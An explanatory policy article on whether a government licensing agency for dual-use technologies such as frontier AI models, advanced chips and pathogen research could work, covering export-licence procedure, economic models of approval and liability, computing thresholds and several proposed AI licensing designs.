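# Could a Licensing Agency for Dual-Use Technologies Work?

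## What a licensing agency for dual-use technology would decide

A licensing agency for dual-use technology is a government body that decides whether a company, laboratory or individual may build, use, publish, sell or export something that has ordinary civilian uses but can also do serious harm. Governments already run such agencies for particular fields. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods, software and know-how with military potential. Whether such an agency would work for newer technologies, especially artificial intelligence, is still disputed.

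For AI, the argument over licensing has become a practical one. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above some scale of capability. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded to that proposal in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Since June 2026 the US government has in practice decided when some AI models could reach the public. It has no licensing law for this, and the executive order behind its testing program disclaims any mandatory licensing, as the left-leaning Center for American Progress noted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the arrangement as de facto licensing.

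### Dual-use technology

A dual-use technology has legitimate civilian uses and can also serve military or seriously harmful ends. US export law defines the term more narrowly. In the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 730.3 "Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The same provision extends the regulations to some purely civilian items, so the agency's power is not limited to dual-use items.

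The same AI chip may or may not need an export license, depending on the customer and the quantity. Universities buy the processors that train large AI models for ordinary research, a few hundred at a time, and Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* argues that treating each one as a security matter may be an overreaction. The worry is what someone can do with many thousands of them wired together. The export rules have moved in that direction. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a license to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and a November 2026 rule adds five more. The rule also requires a license for chips bound for any data center in the world that rents out large volumes of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

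A pathogen experiment can be dual-use even if no army is interested in the result. Work that shows how an animal virus could spread between people helps health agencies decide which strains to watch, but the published method could also help someone make such a virus. The Centre for Future Generations points to a US rule on pathogen research that defines dual use much more broadly, covering possible effects on public health, crops, animals and the environment as well as national security.

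The third example is an AI model that finds flaws in software. The software owner's security staff can use it to repair the flaws, and a criminal can use it to exploit them. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, applied the term "dual-use" to general-purpose models with such abilities; the European Union's AI Act does not use the term. Officials can trace chips because they are physical, but a model is a file, and anyone who holds a copy of a model or a paper can make another. This difference affects nearly everything a licensing agency might try to do.

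### How a license differs from other controls

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defines a permit as discretionary, judicially reviewable permission that an agency grants under a statute to do something the statute would otherwise prohibit. Permission that fits this definition is a permit whatever it is called. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pesticides, which manufacturers must "register" with the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency weighs costs and benefits before it accepts a registration, so in substance it is issuing licenses.

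True registration demands less of developers than a license does. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers of frontier models (those at or beyond the most capable now available) tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data and computing power went into it, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet a standard or pass a test. Hadfield would also penalize businesses that buy an unregistered model, so the government could in effect take a model off the market by suspending its registration. That is a considerable power, but the developer can still proceed unless an official steps in, whereas a license requires approval first.

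Mandatory testing requires a developer to look for dangers and perhaps report them, but it doesn't settle what happens next. The Brookings essay observes that the 2023 executive order required developers to attack their own models in search of faults but did not create a license. An audit brings in an outsider to check the developer's systems or records. Guha and colleagues concede that the line between auditing and licensing blurs, because an agency that inspects an applicant's research before approving a product does much of what an auditor does. The difference is whether the developer may proceed in the meantime. Liability applies after harm is done, when a court makes the developer pay for it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to the fear that some harms from AI would be too severe for that remedy.

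An activity that needs a license may not start until an official approves it, but the approval need not be individual. ACUS distinguishes specific permits, which an agency tailors to one applicant after studying the facts, from general permits, which approve a whole category of activity in advance. It recommends specific permits where effects are large and vary from case to case, and general permits where they are small and predictable. Dual-use technology includes many activities of both kinds, so an agency would probably want general permits for the bulk of harmless activity and individual review for the rest, though it is hard to decide which activities belong in which group.

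### Points of control

An agency can require a license at several stages in a technology's life. The earliest is development, when the model is trained or the experiment is run. Guha and colleagues report that advocates of licensing AI at this stage worry that thieves may steal a model, staff may leak it, or a small trial may put it into circulation. The developer may also never intend a wide release, and so never need a release license. Smith adds the computing site as a point of control, since a model trained in a badly secured data center is easy to steal before anyone has applied to release it.

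The agency would also have to decide whether to regulate internal use, since a company can run a powerful model for its own purposes without selling it to anyone. Hadfield leaves open whether even a registration check should apply when a business uses a model only internally.

Publication, unlike sale, is irreversible. Once a developer uploads a model in full, Smith notes, anyone can download or modify it, and the same holds for a scientific paper. A seller who keeps the model on its own computers and charges for access can still cut customers off. Export is the oldest point of control for dual-use goods, and the law defines it broadly. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)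 presents the November 2026 chip rule as a way to stop customers from remotely using chips that they could not lawfully import.

A government could require a license at one or several of these points. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would hold a license for its data center, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a model there and a third to release it. A government could also issue a single license before training and attach duties to every later stage, or license only the release and refuse it if the training had been careless. An early license covers more of the danger, but the official has less evidence to judge by, because an untrained model has no abilities to test.

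### One application from filing to withdrawal

The export rules illustrate the day-to-day work. Suppose a US company wants to ship servers full of advanced chips to a data-center operator abroad. The deadlines in this example come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, as it stood in March 2026.

The company must first find out whether its servers need a license. It can ask BIS to classify them, and BIS must answer within 14 calendar days. If they need one, the company files an application describing the servers, the buyer and the intended use. A 90-day clock starts when BIS enters the completed application in its electronic system.

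Within nine days BIS must ask for missing papers, return the application because no license is necessary, approve it, announce that it intends to refuse, or refer it to other departments. BIS considers the item and its use, the reliability of every party, and any intelligence the government holds. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite legal grounds. If a department misses the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection.

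If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee has 14 days to decide. A department that dislikes the decision has five days to appeal to a higher committee, which has 11 days to vote. The next appeal, to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, has the same two limits, and a department then has five days to appeal to the President. Together with the first nine days and the 30 for review, these limits add up to 90 days. A case can take well over 90 days even if every deadline is met, because the clock stops while the company answers questions, officials check the foreign buyer, or governments consult each other.

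If BIS approves, the license covers only the named items, uses and parties, up to a stated quantity and value, normally for four years. BIS may attach conditions, which the company must pass on in writing to whoever has to obey them. If BIS intends to refuse, it sends the company a letter giving the legal basis, the reasons so far as national security allows, and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The company has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter.

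The company then has another 45 days to appeal under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*. The Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the bureau decides the appeal, so the agency reviews its own refusal. The Under Secretary may decline to hold a hearing but must give written reasons within "a reasonable time", and the decision is final within the government. The denial stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. If the case reaches a court, the government may show the judge classified evidence that the company never sees.

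BIS can also suspend or revoke any license without notice after approving it, and it can order a shipment already at sea to turn back. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue. These powers work fairly well for shipments of servers, but revoking a license would not retrieve a model or a virus sequence already on the internet.

### Six tests of feasibility

Whether an agency could do this work for a fast-moving technology depends on six separate factors. An agency with excellent scientists may still take three years to decide on an application, and one that decides quickly may approve whatever its largest applicants submit.

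1. Can the agency tell what needs a license? Several AI proposals draw the line at the computing power used in training. Guha and colleagues object that smaller models keep matching larger ones, so the line soon misses models it was meant to catch. Some suppliers will also never apply. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves and still sends out vehicles to hunt for pirate radio stations, and its former chairman expects freely available models to create the same problem for AI.

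2. Can it judge the risk? Crash tests are useful because engineers know how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no set task, which leaves Guha and colleagues asking what standard a regulator could hold it to. Smith, writing in January 2024, thought the science of evaluating AI was still in its infancy.

3. Can it decide in time? Guha and colleagues cite the Food and Drug Administration, whose median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though researchers suspected that the agency had saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. AI developers also revise their products constantly, and someone has to say when a revision is large enough to need a new license.

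4. Are its errors tolerable? A false approval lets a dangerous application through, and a false refusal blocks a harmless one. For a given quality of evidence, fewer of one means more of the other. Refusals have costs for safety too: Guha and colleagues warn that restricting access may keep outsiders from finding a technology's faults.

5. Can it resist applicants and politicians? The former FCC chairman's complaint is that broadcast licenses came to protect the businesses that held them more than the public. The Center for American Progress fears pressure from above, and imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own.

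6. Can the government staff it and pay for it? Smith points out that expertise in machine learning sits mostly in industry and universities. The agency would have to hire some of those people away, keep them, and buy enough computing power to run its own tests.

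## Formal models of approval before release

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the economics of liability and safety regulation. A license is an especially demanding form of safety regulation. The choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm and would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

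### Shavell's four conditions

Liability works well when a company understands its risks better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. AI developers know their own models better than an outside agency would. But much of the danger in dual-use technology comes from what other people do with it, and the government may know more about that, as when export officials have intelligence about a foreign buyer. If a model has abilities that nobody has tested, neither side knows much about them, so comparing what each side knows doesn't help to choose between liability and approval before release.

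The threat of damages deters a developer less when an accident could cost more than the developer can pay. Suppose an accident would cost society $1 trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A developer with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that each year on prevention, although society would gain from spending up to $1 billion. A university laboratory or a start-up has far less to lose, so the threat of damages would hardly affect what it does.

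A lawsuit also needs a defendant. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and a published virus sequence could cause harm years later in another country. Even if the victims find the developer, the developer can argue that the criminal was to blame. Approval before release has a clear advantage here because the agency knows who is applying.

A licensing agency has to examine every applicant, while a court examines only those whose activity has already done harm. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that this makes the negligence rule, under which careless injurers pay, cheaper to administer than regulation. The savings are largest when accidents are rare, but they are worth little if the developer is bankrupt or unknown by the time the case comes to court.

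Those responsible for mass harm may be unable to pay for it or may never be sued. Both problems favor requiring approval, and they probably outweigh the extra cost. Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. The same reasoning doesn't cover every use of a dual-use technology. For example, a firm that uses an AI model to sort invoices can usually pay for its mistakes, and its customers know whom to sue.

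### False approvals and false refusals

Even where the case for requiring approval is strong, officials still have to tell dangerous applications from harmless ones. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications, of which 10 (1%) are dangerous. Its reviewers detect 90% of the dangerous ones and mistakenly refuse 5% of the harmless ones. They stop 9 dangerous applications and miss 1, but they also refuse about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of their refusals are correct. The figures are invented, but any screening for something rare has this problem.

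In this example the agency refuses 5.5 harmless applications for every dangerous one it stops. Leaving aside delay and the agency's budget, the screening is worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than 5.5 times the damage of a false refusal. The table below uses the same reviewers and changes only the number of dangerous applications.

| Dangerous applications per 1,000 | Stopped | Missed | Harmless applications refused | Share of refusals that are right | Break-even cost of a miss, in false refusals |
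|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 2% | 56 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 49% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% | 0.5 |

If approving a dangerous application does a thousand times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, screening is still worthwhile when only one application in 18,000 is dangerous. But the agency would then refuse about 1,000 harmless applications for each dangerous one it stopped. Its refusals would seem almost always wrong to applicants, and it would have trouble proving otherwise because the disasters it prevented would never happen. By the same arithmetic, careful screening is not worthwhile when a mistaken approval does little harm, and some scholars hold for this reason that thorough patent review is not worth its cost.

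An agency can trade one error for the other by changing how many reviewers must object to block an application. Suppose two reviewers, each as accurate as the one above, make their mistakes independently. If either can block an application, they stop 99% of the dangerous ones but refuse nearly 10% of the harmless ones. If both must object, they stop only 81% of the dangerous ones but refuse 2 or 3 harmless applications out of 990. Real reviewers read the same file and tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second reviewer would change the error rates less than this example suggests.

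Approving a harmful product can kill people, and so can delaying a useful one. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), give examples of both errors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An FDA epidemiologist suggested that the painkiller Vioxx, which the agency had approved, was responsible for 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. A critic of the agency estimated that the late arrival of one heart drug caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting warn that this estimate was not based on a rigorous statistical method.

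### Applicants choose what to submit

The example takes the 1,000 applications as given, but in practice companies decide what to submit and when, with the agency's likely answer in mind. Carpenter and Ting model this as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm has a product of uncertain quality and knows more about the product's prospects than the regulator does. The firm can run up to two tests, whose results are public, and then submit the product or give up. Each test costs money, and so does submitting. The regulator cannot run tests itself, and it demands higher quality than the firm would need to make a profit.

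A product with good initial prospects meets the regulator's standard after one successful test, while a product with weaker prospects needs two. After a single success, the regulator can't tell which kind it is reviewing. If it approved every application made at that stage, all the firms with weaker products would apply then too. Its best policy is often to refuse some of these applications at random, which makes applying early less attractive to those firms. Firms with the worst products don't apply, but some products that fall just short are approved and some good ones are refused. Carpenter and Ting point out that these errors would disappear if the regulator knew what the firm knew and could run its own experiments. For AI, this is an argument for giving a licensing agency its own testing laboratory.

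In the model, company size also affects the regulator's decisions. Large, experienced firms can test cheaply, so when one applies after little testing, the regulator has less reason to suspect that it is avoiding the cost of another test. The regulator therefore approves these early applications more readily from large firms than from small ones, and makes more false approvals. After long testing, the regulator trusts small firms more. It reasons that a small firm that has kept paying for expensive tests must believe in its product, but wonders why a large firm didn't apply sooner.

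Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on FDA drug approvals. Since nobody can observe a false approval directly, they used signs of one, such as serious safety warnings added later or withdrawal from a foreign market. Among large firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms had fewer apparent false approvals, as predicted, in both datasets. The evidence for the opposite pattern after short development is much weaker, and was statistically significant in one sample of only 18 drugs. This is a weak reason to expect an AI agency to be too trusting of large developers that apply after brief testing.

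They did not test for false refusals. Most drugs that succeed abroad eventually win US approval, and nobody knows which of the drugs that every country refused would have worked. A licensing agency for AI would also rarely learn which of its refusals were mistakes, though it would hear about its false approvals from the news.

### Approval combined with withdrawal and liability

An agency that can withdraw a product after release can correct a mistaken approval. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society. The firm pays for tests before release, and more information arrives while the product is on the market. An ideal planner would follow three cutoffs: abandon the product if the probability that it is good falls too low during testing, release it once that probability is high enough, and withdraw it if later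 evidence is bad enough. An unregulated firm would skip the tests, release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because in the model it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad.

The government can correct this by making the firm pay damages, by ordering products withdrawn, or by requiring approval before release and keeping the power to withdraw. The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures all of it, full liability is enough, because the firm then bears all the costs too. If others receive a large share, full liability discourages the firm from testing products that society would want.

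Once the outside benefits pass a certain level, the best policy is to drop liability and rely on approval. The agency should then set both its approval and withdrawal standards somewhat lower than the ideal planner would, so that firms keep investing in tests. Below that level, the agency should apply the planner's standards and use liability to discourage firms from testing poor products for too long in the hope of eventual approval.

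Schwartzstein and Shleifer, whose model allows for mistakes by both courts and regulators, also find that approval should sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits. In their model, this can make sense when the activity's value to society exceeds the expected harm from too little care.

This result does not support lenient licensing of dual-use technology. Henry and colleagues assume that withdrawing a product ends its harm completely, but withdrawing an AI model could not do that once people have downloaded it. They also assume that the firm pays whatever it owes, which Shavell's second condition gives reason to doubt for mass harm. Test results in their model are public, whereas an AI developer may be able to choose which results an agency sees.

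*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a case closer to a hard-to-reverse release, in which the regulator learns whether an activity is harmful only after it has begun, when undoing it is costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find conditions under which the regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. For a dual-use technology, that promise would be dangerous if the agency could still stop the harm, and would otherwise make little difference.

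### Slow adoption while harms come to light

A regulator can approve a technology for some uses before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to the new one. If those harmful uses emerge, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. The damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become, because the abilities that make it useful also make misuse worse.

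Each year without a disaster lowers the probability, p, that the technology is disastrous. If a disastrous technology would cause a disaster at rate λ, p falls at a rate of λp(1 − p) until one occurs. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt it first, and others follow as p falls.

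Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate their model with a 20% probability of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. They assume that half of the sectors that adopt the new technology would be unable to switch back, and that damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The probability of disaster then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

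In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its abilities, and because faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so waiting a few years loses relatively little. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

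A more doubtful assumption for AI is that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can discover many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that if people learn about the danger from early use, it may be worth trying the technology in a few sectors first. If most learning comes from use, a strict licensing agency could prevent itself from learning about the risks it was set up to judge.

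In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left alone adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They show that a government can improve on this by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring high-damage ones until a set date. This resembles a license for particular uses, and it would suit a regulator deciding whether power stations may rely on an AI system. It would do less to prevent misuse by outsiders. A criminal who downloads an AI model isn't part of any sector and won't apply for a license, so the agency would have to control the model's release to address that danger.

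### Delay, staff, politics and rivals abroad

The screening example left out the harm of waiting, which applicants bear whether or not the agency makes a mistake. If review does each harmless applicant even a tenth as much harm as a refusal would, a miss in the 1% case must be as harmful as 16.5 false refusals, up from 5.5, for screening to break even. Delays also tend to grow sharply as reviewers approach their full workload.

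The 90% detection rate was also an assumption, and a real agency would have to pay for the staff and equipment to achieve it. If weaker staff detect only half of the dangerous applications and refuse 10% of the harmless ones, the break-even figure rises to about 20. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that approval takes industry expertise, which is hard to develop in fast-moving fields, and that companies can capture specialized regulators. Their formal model includes neither problem and assumes that the regulator maximizes social welfare.

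Real officials also have careers to protect. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) models a regulator that outsiders will later judge using information it lacked when it decided. Such a regulator limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information. Political pressure can also push a regulator to approve more or sooner, but none of the three approval models includes a legislature or a president.

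These models also leave out other countries. Suppose half of the dangerous products that the agency stops would reach the public anyway from a foreign supplier. The agency would prevent half as much harm while refusing as many harmless applications, so the break-even figure in the 1% case would double to 11. If an equivalent model can already be downloaded from abroad, a refusal at home prevents almost no harm, and the applicant still loses the sale.

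## Proposed designs for an AI licensing agency and their critics

In May 2023, Sam Altman described to the Senate an agency that would set safety standards for powerful AI and revoke the licenses of developers who broke them. Microsoft's president soon made a similar proposal, according to the Brookings essay. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would require licenses for advanced models. Congress has not enacted it.

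In July 2026, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that OpenAI had made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model, but thought the request excessive for the safety problems officials had found in their review. The same month, Altman praised a different plan, for a standards body that AI companies would fund.

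### Four detailed designs

Altman's testimony did not specify which models would need a license, what evidence developers would have to supply, who would decide, or what would happen to a developer who went ahead without a license. Others have tried to fill in these details.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of license. To get and keep a deployment license, a developer would have to meet safety standards, such as testing for dangerous abilities and letting outside experts examine the model. A development license would apply earlier and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Some research already needs approval at this stage. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

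Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. They proposed waiting until evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. By 2026, according to Eastland and Cook, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials and business leaders.

*Certified Safe* (2024) lays out an approval process. A developer that plans a large enough training run first applies for permission to train. The application describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will develop, and confirms that the agreed security measures are in place. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to test each one. The regulator then checks the results and, if the model passes, issues a document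 that sets out how the developer may release it and which precautions must continue afterwards.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft in much this way. As evidence that the method works, *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. The figure leaves out crashes abroad. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia and killed 346 people. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and an AI agency with too few experts would be tempted to leave it to developers' employees too.

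ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes the strictest design. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would require one license to train a large model, another to run a large data center, and a third to build an application on a licensed model. It would also ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems. ControlAI wanted to turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It tests AI models but is still part of the Commerce Department.

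Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with lighter duties. At first, companies would notify the government before large training runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before each run and again before release. The proposal builds on reporting duties in the 2023 executive order, which has since been rescinded.

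| Design | What needs a license | Evidence | Who decides | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | General-purpose models that could be dangerous, at first those trained with the most computing | Risk assessments and outside review | Left open | Fines, public naming, loss of license |
| *Certified Safe* | Models above a computing threshold | Experiments for each requirement | A regulator modeled on the FAA | No legal release without approval |
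| ControlAI | Training above 10^25 operations, large data centers, applications | Plans for reducing risk and shutting systems down | A commission from both parties, with an expert board | Shutdown orders |
| Belfield | Training above 10^26 operations, with the threshold rising over time | A safety case before training, independent tests before release | Regulators | Halted training, loss of access to chips |

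### Why computing thresholds date quickly

All four designs first sort models by the number of arithmetic operations needed to train them. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Belfield explains that this approach is attractive because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, while a model's abilities often become clear only after training, or even after release.

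The amount of computing used in training has become a poor guide to which models are most capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them advanced the frontier, and Belfield's threshold would not have covered them. Belfield had expected that leading models would keep growing and that the threshold would therefore have to rise.

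Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount they need falls by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. By then it would fall below even ControlAI's much lower threshold.

Some of a model's ability also comes from computing done when someone uses it, which a training threshold doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1 and the smaller o1-mini, both from 2024, which worked through a problem before answering and did better when given more time. The smaller model could outperform many leading ones at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

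Developers and officials could also disagree about how to count the computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include computing used to generate training data or to repeat part of a run that failed. A developer near the threshold would have an incentive to use whichever method kept its total below the threshold, and the agency would have to inspect its records to find out which method it had used. Public estimates would be little help, since Kaplan wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing behind Claude models.

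If an agency kept lowering the computing threshold, more and more ordinary businesses would cross it as computing got cheaper. California legislators tried to prevent this by amending SB 1047 to cover only models that had also cost at least $100 million to train. This test spares small companies but misses capable models that were cheap to train.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different trigger in July 2026. He would count a model as frontier if it reached certain scores on tests that a standards body chose and regularly updated (quoted in Hindustan Times, *‘Future is not yet written’*). Test scores should identify an efficient model as easily as a wasteful one. But they can only trigger a requirement for a license to release a model, not to train one, because an untrained model has no scores.

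Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings regulation. An agency could run the tests itself if developers were required to give it access. Developers currently decide for each release what outside testers may see, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026).

### What counts as evidence of safety

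Guha and colleagues found that proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all left unclear who in government should enforce the rules, how to stop their scope from growing, and what standard to apply when experts had not agreed on one. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues considered the available tests inadequate. Three years later, the Council on Foreign Relations article still finds no settled science of assessing frontier models. Developers' models soon reach top scores on existing tests, and a certificate is of little use if the system keeps changing after it is issued.

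*Certified Safe* deals with part of this problem by having the regulator write requirements for each model instead of one standard for all models. The regulator would still have to know what to require, and *Certified Safe* counts the list of requirements and the experiments to test them among the major challenges for its plan.

Officials would also have to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Anderljung and colleagues would let the developer release the model under close monitoring, and might treat it as free of severe risk after about 12 months without clear evidence of danger. ControlAI would allow neither development nor release without a strong case that the model was safe. The more lenient rule is reasonable for a model that the developer keeps on its own computers. For other models, whether the rule is reasonable depends on how strictly Anderljung and colleagues would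 limit who may receive a copy.

Daniel Carpenter, who modeled drug approval with Ting, compared AI with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). He and Ezell think the comparison fits poorly in several respects. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms. Risks may spread from one system to another, and many companies may help build and run a single model.

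A single approval before release would not solve these problems. The staged designs do better because the regulator keeps some control after release, and ControlAI's application license would cover companies that adapt someone else's model. But it would also require a huge number of licenses, since everyone who built a product on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose and industry. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that closely resemble existing ones, but someone would still have to check the resemblance.

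ControlAI's data-center license would add to the agency's workload, because it starts at only 10^17 operations per second. About a hundred Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip in 2023, can reach that speed, and universities buy chips in larger batches. A data center at the threshold would have to run at full speed for more than three years to train one model that needed a training license.

### Incumbents, free models and enforcement

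In the Brookings essay, the former FCC chairman objects that licenses shut out competitors. Holders of spectrum licenses gained near-monopolies and turned their economic power into political power. But the FCC has to limit the number of licenses because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, while an AI agency could license every developer that met its standards.

Cost is a more likely barrier to new companies. Belfield answers that compliance would cost little compared with a frontier training run, which only a few companies could afford anyway. This was a good answer when every frontier model needed an enormous training run. If efficient methods let smaller companies catch up, the same paperwork and delay would burden them more, and exempting them would leave capable models unlicensed.

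The essay also argues that free models make a license for the largest developers impractical. A release license would stop a US developer from publishing a dangerous model, which answers part of this objection, but it would not bind a foreign developer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Eastland and Cook described as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

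The former chairman would prefer an agency that set standards for the effects of AI and applied them to everyone, as the FCC does when it limits radio signals from electronic devices, including the talking doll Tickle Me Elmo. But the danger of an AI model is much harder to measure than radio interference, so the agency would face the same shortage of good tests.

Belfield would punish uncooperative developers by cutting off their supply of advanced chips. The threat is strongest when training takes tens of thousands of chips and weakens as capable models need fewer. It also does little about models a company has already trained. *Certified Safe* predicts that enforcement will be difficult when companies use an unapproved model internally, because outsiders may never see it, and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

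Proposals also differ on which part of government should do the licensing. Smith considers the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls and AI testing, and the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets. ControlAI proposes commissioners with staggered terms, which should make it harder for one president to replace them all at once. Anderljung and colleagues worry more about expertise, because officials who know much less than the companies they regulate are easier for those companies to capture.

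### Regulating the company, or keeping a registry

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of the problems with thresholds by regulating companies instead of models. In their example, the rules would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. Spending changes more slowly than the technology, and legislators can follow it more easily. Such a rule would have covered Anthropic in 2026 however efficiently it trained each model. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that leading companies will keep needing a lot of it in total.

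Company-wide rules can also address risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might fail to protect an important training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

A developer could try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already treats related companies as one in some areas, such as banking, and that there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. They have more difficulty with small companies that build something dangerous. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely among developers behind the frontier, though they favor spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

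Their approach determines which companies must deal with the agency, but not when those companies need permission. They suggest that developers report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whether or not it involves a new model. That wording is loose but tolerable in a reporting rule. Under a licensing system, a developer that misjudged whether a decision qualified could break the law by going ahead, so the agency would still have to define which changes need approval.

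A registry like Hadfield's would be cheaper to run than a licensing system, and officials could use its records to choose a better trigger later. It would still need a rule for who must register, and officials would still lack agreed standards for deciding whether to suspend a registration.

### An industry-run standards body

Hassabis modeled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would fund the body, but independent experts would hold a majority on its board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* (2026). Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it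 in the United States, so the body would in effect be licensing releases.

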